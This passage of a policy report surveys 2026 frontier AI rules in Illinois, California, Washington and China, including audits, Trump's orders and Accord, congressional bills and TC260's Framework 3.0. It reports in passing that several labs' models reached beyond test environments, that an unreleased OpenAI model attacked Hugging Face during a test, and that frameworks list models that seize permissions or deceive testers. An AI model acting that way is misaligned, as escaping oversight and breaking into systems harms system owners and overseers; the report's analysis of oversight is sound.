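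Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law's main novelty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Neither California nor New York requires this. Most of SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to undergo audits start a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The delay for frameworks makes little practical difference, since the same companies already publish one for California.

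The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Illinois Senate passed it, also requires companies to disclose more to the public. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, a company must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. It must also provide the risk summaries in its transparency reports in a machine-readable format, so that others can check its claims more easily. The bill's whistleblower protections are close to California's, and it requires a disclosure statement, similar to New York's, that companies renew every year.

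### California prepares a market for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two further laws, neither of which requires a developer to publish anything. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply for this status, what qualifies them and when they lose it. It must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No developer has to hire such an organisation, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit under these standards, but the audit does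 not settle the case.

The California legislature had considered a more ambitious plan. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors, including advanced standards well beyond the legal minimum.

CIO Dive reported that the companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A 2025 draft also let the public report misconduct by auditors. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated that version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

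Together, the two laws address the shortage of auditors that worried the drafters of SB 53. Illinois will start requiring audits on the date of California's deadline for publishing its criteria for a competent verifier. It is not yet clear whether the same firms will serve as auditors in both states.

| Law | Dates | Responsible body | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Safety framework, transparency reports, whistleblower protection |
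| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Framework "in detail", transparency reports, disclosure statement every two years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; in force 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | Framework, transparency reports, yearly disclosure statement, published audit results, whistleblower protection |
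| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | Criteria for recognised verifiers; developers may choose to use them |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Government Operations Agency (in the 2025 drafts) | Register of AI auditors and standards for them |

### Disclosure instead of approval

California's legislators argued for this design in the opening findings of SB 53. They wrote that the leading developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. In their view, a legal duty would make the reports comparable and give the government timely information without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

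The design also suits a state that does not know where the limits should be. To approve or refuse models, officials would have to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and revise their answer with every generation of models. Under SB 53, the company publishes its own answer, and the attorney general can sue if it does not do what it said. Unlike under the voluntary frameworks, a company that releases a model without the safeguards it promised can now be fined.

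A weakness of SB 53, which the EU's Code shares, is that companies write the commitments they must keep. A developer could set its threshold for dangerous hacking ability so high that no model reaches it for years, and would comply with SB 53 as long as it published the threshold and followed it. It could also raise the threshold when a new model came close, and wait up to 30 days to explain the change. Fining companies for breaking their own rules may encourage them to write vaguer ones. The Code requires a signatory to find the risk acceptable before it goes ahead, whereas SB 53 doesn't forbid a developer to release a model it considers dangerous unless its own framework does.

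Defenders can reply that publication makes lax limits visible. If one company's threshold is far above its competitors', journalists and customers can ask why, and legislators get evidence for a stricter law. This is plausible if frameworks are specific enough to compare, but the ban on misleading statements does not cover a framework that is merely vague. The legislature did not claim that transparency was sufficient, and acknowledged in its findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York's office could narrow the gap by using its rule-making power to require more detail.

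### Three sets of rules and few readers

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026), describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. A developer that operates nationwide must now deal with three authorities, keep two disclosure statements current, and meet incident-reporting deadlines that differ by state. Laws in other states could add further differences.

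So far, however, the three state laws are fairly uniform. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as versions of one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. California and New York require frameworks and transparency reports with identical content, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company should therefore be able to use one framework in all three states if it follows New York's more detailed standard. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that matching laws in California and New York could be harder for the federal government to displace, which may have given legislators another reason to copy one another.

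California and New York can also let companies meet state incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. The Illinois Senate's text would accept a federal standard in place of the whole Act, but only if that standard also required independent audits. The extra cost of three laws is therefore mostly administrative for now, and small for companies with revenue above $500 million. It would grow if New York's office began to write rules that the other states did not follow.

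A harder problem is ensuring that someone checks whether what the companies publish is accurate. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of SB 53 largely supports this argument. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports of critical incidents, but the law does not tell any official to check a framework or a transparency report. It also gives no official a specific power to examine a model or the tests behind a company's summary. Its whistleblower protections exclude contractors and most employees outside safety work.

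The later laws partly meet this criticism. New York will have an office, funded by developers, whose only task is to administer the RAISE Act. The office will still have to compete for experts with the companies it oversees, which pay far more than a state government. In Illinois, the auditor will see unredacted documents and report whether the company has substantially complied, so officials will not have to start from the company's own account. The audit tests compliance, including whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with lenient limits could pass easily. California's verification organisations are meant to have the expertise to assess the risks themselves, but developers do not have to hire one.

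## How the US federal government deals with frontier AI

No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier AI developers. Several bills would, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Presidents have mainly relied on instructions to their own agencies and promises from companies. When the government has used binding powers over AI, it has drawn them from older statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

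### From Biden's order to Trump's Action Plan

In 2023 fifteen leading American companies made voluntary commitments on AI to President Biden, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on those commitments. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying mainly to the government in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The main exception was a requirement that developers report very large training runs.

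Days after Biden signed his October 2023 executive order on AI, the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their new models before release. The institute remained after Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That June the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national-security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on assessing foreign models. CAISI can test American models only with their developers' consent, and it cannot delay a release.

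The White House issued Trump's AI Action Plan and three executive orders on 23 July 2025. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), one order told agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first. Another sped up the building of data centres, and the third promoted exports of American AI. The plan gave frontier developers no new safety duties, but it gave CAISI the lead in testing frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with the companies. According to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan used firmer language about foreign adversaries, stressing export controls, protection of intellectual property and security screening.

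### Pre-emption without a statute

The administration has put more pressure on the states than on the companies. It wants one national rule for AI, but Congress has not passed one. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Trump then tried to curb state AI laws through Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot itself override state law, which takes a federal statute or an agency rule authorised by one. The order instead directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" from part of their federal broadband grants.

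Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House published a framework in March 2026 for legislation that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under it, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied pre-emption allows a court to set aside a state law that conflicts with federal law, even if Congress never said that it should. The argument looks weak against the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, since there is no federal scheme for frontier safety for them to conflict with. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

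So far, these measures have influenced states more through pressure than through legal force. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Connecticut and Illinois still passed new laws. As of December 2026, the three state frontier AI laws remain in place, and only Congress or a court could change that without the states'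 agreement.

### An early look at new models

In spring 2026 the administration became more interested in the dangers of the models themselves. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. He writes that officials had spent the previous months dismissing concerns about AI and national security.

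Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft would have given the government access to a new model for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. The signed order allows 30 days.

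Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order set the same deadline for creating a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer may ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities.

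The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore ignore the framework without breaking any rule. If a developer does take part, the assessment covers only the model's hacking abilities, and the developer can keep using the model internally during the assessment.

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls its logic "structurally identical" to that of Biden's order. Both presidents wanted the government to see powerful models before the public does, but Biden required reports on very large training runs, whatever the model could do, while Trump invites companies to submit models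 for testing for one danger.

CAISI gained little from the order, which does not name it. The NSA makes the decision, and NIST, CAISI's parent body, serves only as the channel for consulting the Commerce secretary. BGR notes that even this consultation was a late addition. CAISI also has no basis in statute, so a later administration could close it as easily as this one renamed it. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft in June would have written CAISI into law.

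### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop their own models, did not sign.

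Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. His Executive Order 14434 tells agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents where the law allows, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The order also gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition. Researchers usually use the term for AI that far exceeds human abilities, and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban AI of that kind.

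The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, and that ensure its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
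- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The first promise responds to that summer's events. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond a test environment. The promise also covers training, so on paper it applies earlier in a model's development than Trump's June order.

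Nobody can enforce the Accord itself, because no statute backs it and it names no regulator, deadline or penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord does not set a testing method or create a common government-appointed auditor, so each company can choose an auditor and agree on the tests with it. The four layers do not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, and committed themselves to the steps in the meantime.

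### Clayton's Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, in a post on his social network. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, and the head of the federal personnel office, Scott Kupor. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in the technology industry, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

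The Force coordinates federal policy and must report to Trump within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) describes two main tasks. The Force will recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and other failures, and suggest better responses, including under powers the agencies already have. The Force has no regulatory powers of its own, since a president cannot create those with an announcement, so its leaders can act only through the offices they already hold.

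Its visible results by early December were mostly organisational. On 5 November the Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force to work with Clayton, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It is separate from the department's AI Litigation Task Force, which challenges state laws. The new task force is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud. That mandate does not obviously cover a developer whose own agents break into someone else's computers.

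### Where Washington has used binding powers

In June 2026, a binding Commerce Department order closed Anthropic's two newest models to foreign nationals. The department can issue such orders under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it restrict exports of sensitive technology. Under its regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. The government can therefore restrict who uses a model very quickly, without a new law. But export controls are designed to keep technology away from particular people and countries, and they do not require a developer to make a model safer for the Americans who keep using it.

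The department uses the same powers over the chips that train AI models. On 16 November it issued an interim rule on a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later it put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the firms it names. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

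An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, and Axios reported that the inquiry concerned safety. The FTC's authority comes from the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, whose Section 5 prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency can compel companies to hand over documents. The ban on deception also gives the promises in the Accord a little legal weight, but the Act sets no safety standard for models. The inquiry puts Ferguson in an unusual position because he also helps to lead a Force whose stated aim is to keep the same companies ahead of the world.

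Trump's June order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws against hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud.

### A Democratic Congress and its bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. From January they will hold at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. A new House caucus on AI safety and innovation already has more than two dozen members from both parties. House Democrats have not decided whether to create a select committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose the idea because the new committee would take over part of their work.

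The new majority cannot legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override a Trump veto of an AI bill, 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach but expects that an override would be hard to get without weakening the bill. He sees better prospects for measures with support in both parties, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting.

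Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most developed general bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The original version would cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Large developers would publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, much as in Illinois. The largest developers would also retain a federally licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time.

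The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The three state laws have no equivalent emergency power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

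The disputed part of the bill is its pre-emption of state laws. An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state rules for three years. Bullock called that draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would have displaced so many state laws. The narrower July version would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

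On 19 November Trahan published the outline of a rewrite that would make the federal rules a floor, so that states could keep laws that protect people more. The new version would also add audit and disclosure duties on recursive self-improvement. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. A floor could be difficult to apply because someone has to decide which law is more protective. For example, a court might have to compare a state law that requires more audits with a federal one that gives officials stronger emergency powers.

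Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, wants his AI Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that he introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that attack, because it applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

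Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a bipartisan AI safety bill in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal would go furthest towards licensing, with a system modelled on national bank charters (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

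| Proposal | Sponsors | Stage in early December 2026 | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act | Obernolte (Republican), Lieu (Democrat) | Introduced 27 April | Combines more than 20 earlier proposals, including support for whistleblowers |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan (Democrat) | Introduced 23 July; full text of the rewrite not published | Frameworks, audits, emergency orders by the secretary of commerce |
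| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran (Republican) | Introduced 23 July; in committee | Companies must be able to shut systems down; the Department of Homeland Security can order it |
| National AI Charter Act | Jayapal (Democrat) | Framework published 1 October; not introduced | Federal charter for AI companies; approval of high-risk systems before release |
| AI safety outline | Jacobs (Democrat), Maloy (Republican), Beyer (Democrat) | Published 19 November | Full bill still to come |

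### Speed, China and one national rule

The administration's case begins with the race against China. When Clayton took over the Force, he said, "The risk of not being first is high." He argued that falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, and that being first would make it easier to deal with them. The June order credits American success partly to the country's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trump has also argued, according to Khaleej Times, that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse the technology.

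In September a coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked the Senate for nearly the opposite. In their letter (ARI 2026), they urged Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" and had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

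The China argument depends on how much a safety law would slow American developers. Most of the FRONTIER Act's routine duties resemble those the largest companies already have under state law, so they would probably add little delay. An emergency order or a long review before release could delay developers much longer. Amodei accepts that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, but he still wants a legal speed limit on self-improvement. The administration's approval of chip sales to China also complicates its argument. According to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped.

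Relying on law enforcement leaves a gap. Prosecutors can charge a hacker who uses an AI agent to attack a bank, but in the incidents the critics' letter describes, models escaped human oversight and broke into systems themselves, so there may be no hacker to charge. The groups therefore want models independently examined before companies deploy them, including internally.

The two sides of the preemption debate disagree less about having one national rule than they appear to. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that the question was whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, agreed that a strong federal law could provide a common standard if Congress matched the best state protections.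 Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Industry's evidence for the cost of many state laws mostly concerns AI rules other than those on frontier models. Schruers's examples on the panel were age checks and conflicting privacy requirements. His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. The state laws on frontier models are few and similar, so a single federal rule would save frontier developers much less paperwork than these figures suggest.

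## China's regulations, standards and AI Safety Governance Framework

China, like the United States, has no general law on AI. The authorities add AI provisions to older laws, issue separate rules for particular kinds of service, and leave much of the detail to technical standards. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, describes this as a consistent strategy. So far, almost all discussion of AI's most extreme dangers has been in the least binding of these texts.

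### Five layers, from statute to guidance

| Layer | Example | Issuer | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Cybersecurity Law, with an AI article since January 2026 | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Yes, but the AI article gives developers no new duties |
| CAC measures | Generative AI (2023), labelling (2025), human-like interaction (2026) | CAC, usually with other ministries | Yes |
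| Mandatory national standards | Labelling of AI-generated content; agent safety (in drafting) | National standards authorities | Yes |
| Recommended standards and technical guidance | Agent identity | National standards authorities | Only if a rule or contract refers to them |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Version 3.0 (September 2026) | TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, under the CAC's guidance | No |

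The statute covers AI in the least detail. China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article, in force since 1 January 2026, that commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen safety supervision. According to AI Safety in China, the article mainly signals that AI matters to cybersecurity policy. It does not address specific risks, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. The article places almost no obligations on developers, though the law's older network security duties still apply to AI companies.

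The CAC's measures have more practical effect. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. They therefore do not apply to a laboratory that uses an unreleased model to build the next one. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", keep out prohibited content such as calls to overthrow the state, and use training data from lawful sources. Services that could sway public opinion must also register with the authorities.

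The labelling rules of 2025 require a visible label on much AI-generated material and a hidden one in the file's metadata. A third set of rules, for services that imitate a human personality, took effect on 15 July 2026. These rules ban companies from offering virtual partners to minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, published in the South China Morning Post shortly before the deadline, reports that the two companies were changing their products to comply.

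National standards are coded GB if they are mandatory, GB/T if they are recommended and GB/Z if they are technical guidance. A mandatory standard can supply the details of a regulation, as in the labelling rules, where the CAC's measures require the label and a GB standard sets details such as its size and position. The document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, is only guidance. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary on China's AI rules, treats it as a foundation for the agent controls in the latest Framework.

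### From a named risk to a condition of sale

TC260 writes the Framework and drafts national standards on AI safety, so companies can read the Framework as early notice of what may become compulsory. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and described version 2.0 of the Framework as a comprehensive account of how the country's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. According to OhmyNews, the Framework usually leads to national standards, which lead to rules for each industry, and companies then grade and manage their own risks by those rules.

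In September 2025 TC260 made preventing loss of control one of the Framework's principles. Its 2026 work plan listed agent safety among six priorities for AI safety standards. According to AI Safety in China, a TC260 report then proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. They cover subjects including testing agents, connecting them to one another and classifying their applications by risk. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued policy opinions on agents. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, has published a translation.

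By September the authorities had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, said it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Once such a standard takes effect, companies cannot legally sell agents that do not meet it.

In early 2024 TC260 published basic security requirements for generative AI services as a technical document, which later became a recommended national standard. The requirements were not formally mandatory, but providers had to assess their services against them when they registered under the 2023 measures, so a company that ignored them would have had trouble launching a chatbot.

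Another draft standard would sort AI applications into five security levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major", according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. An application that ranks differently on different risks would get the highest of those levels. The draft groups the risks into five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. China Briefing notes that these closely match the categories in version 2.0 of the Framework.

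Standards can also start with industry. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, a trade body, told the state broadcaster CCTV that such organisations could bring security firms and their customers together to write group standards, some of which might become industry or national standards. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reprints CCTV's report on the new Framework, including his remarks.

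China has been slow to turn principles on the gravest risks into mandatory standards. A year after TC260 adopted the principle on loss of control, drafting of the mandatory standard for agents had only begun. An agent standard also might not apply to a model that a company never sells.

### Framework 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two of the bodies that helped write it, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre. Both belong to the CAC, which also guided the project, so the regulator was evidently close to the drafting even though a standards committee formally wrote the document. OhmyNews reports that 26 research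 institutes, universities and companies took part.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) begins with what changed over the previous year. According to the framework, AI moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, which makes cyberattacks easier to automate and lets dangers from computer networks spread into the physical world. The framework also briefly raises concern about AI that improves itself. The rest follows the order of the earlier versions, with a classification of risks, then technical measures against them, then governance measures.

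The AI Safety Governance Framework sets out five principles before its classification of risks. It describes promoting innovation as the "first priority" and preventing risk as the starting point and aim of the work. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products and make mistakes under supervision. It also calls for prompt action against risks to the public, national security and human survival.

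The fifth principle is to ensure trustworthy use and prevent loss of control. It calls for stronger defences against agents whose behaviour gets out of control, and for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. The aim is clear, but the principle does not specify who must pursue it or at what point a developer must stop.

TC260 divides the risks into three classes:

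- Inherent risks come from the technology itself. They include invented answers, biased or poisoned training data, security flaws in chips and software, and models that seize permissions or deceive their testers.
- Application risks come from how people use AI. They include agents that misuse their access, robots that injure people, and cheaper and more automated cyberattacks.
- Derivative risks are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, up to AI that escapes human control.

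Loss of control therefore comes up in more than one place. A model that deceives its testers is an inherent risk, an agent that attacks computers on its own initiative is an application risk, and a general escape from human control is a derivative risk. This division makes sense because different people can act on each problem, but a company has to read several chapters to find everything TC260 expects of it on loss of control.

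The document describes safety weaknesses in both closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which Chinese companies have promoted. It says that users may remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and that its maker cannot correct every copy. It also says that outsiders can hardly audit a closed model's safety rules, which the manufacturer sets alone.

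Each class of risk has its own technical measures. The governance chapter covers overall policy design, the capacity to govern AI, sandboxes, stronger safety management and international consensus. According to OhmyNews, the sandboxes have entry criteria for each field and conditions under which a participant is exempt from liability. A CCTV interviewer said that the Framework also sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open-source models. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reprints the interview, which was with Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law.

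The framework then gives separate guidelines for four groups: people who develop models and algorithms, those who build and deploy applications, those who operate them, and those who use them. Customers as well as developers therefore have responsibilities. The EU's Code of Practice and the American state laws on frontier AI, by contrast, deal only with developers. According to CNR, the state's role is to improve the rules and standards and to monitor and evaluate.

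Appendix 1 contains principles for grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, with safeguards matched to the grade. According to OhmyNews, there are five grades. This approach differs from setting a threshold for training compute, since the same model would presumably rank higher in a hospital than in a video game.

Appendix 2 is a framework for managing the risks of agents. It takes up nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages, nearly twice as many as the chapter on governance. Its controls apply from when an operator gives an agent an identity until the operator retires it. OhmyNews compares them with how an employer manages staff. Appendix 3 lists basic principles for trustworthy AI.

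### What versions 1.0 and 2.0 lacked

TC260 has published a version of the framework every September since 2024, a pace Wen describes as taking small, quick steps. The committee wrote version 1.0 to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, according to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). SESEC is a European project that follows standards in China. Version 1.0 covered inherent risks and application risks. It had no system for grading risks and no separate class for wider effects, such as those on employment. Wen credits version 2.0 with adding that class.

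Version 2.0 kept the structure of version 1.0 and added detail. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies the finer classification of risks and the new grading principles as the main changes. Version 1.0 already had a short item, among the ethical risks, on AI that might one day gather resources, copy itself and seek power, so China Briefing is not quite right to credit version 2.0 with adding loss of control to the committee's list of risks. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a principle of the whole document, alongside the first principles for trustworthy AI.

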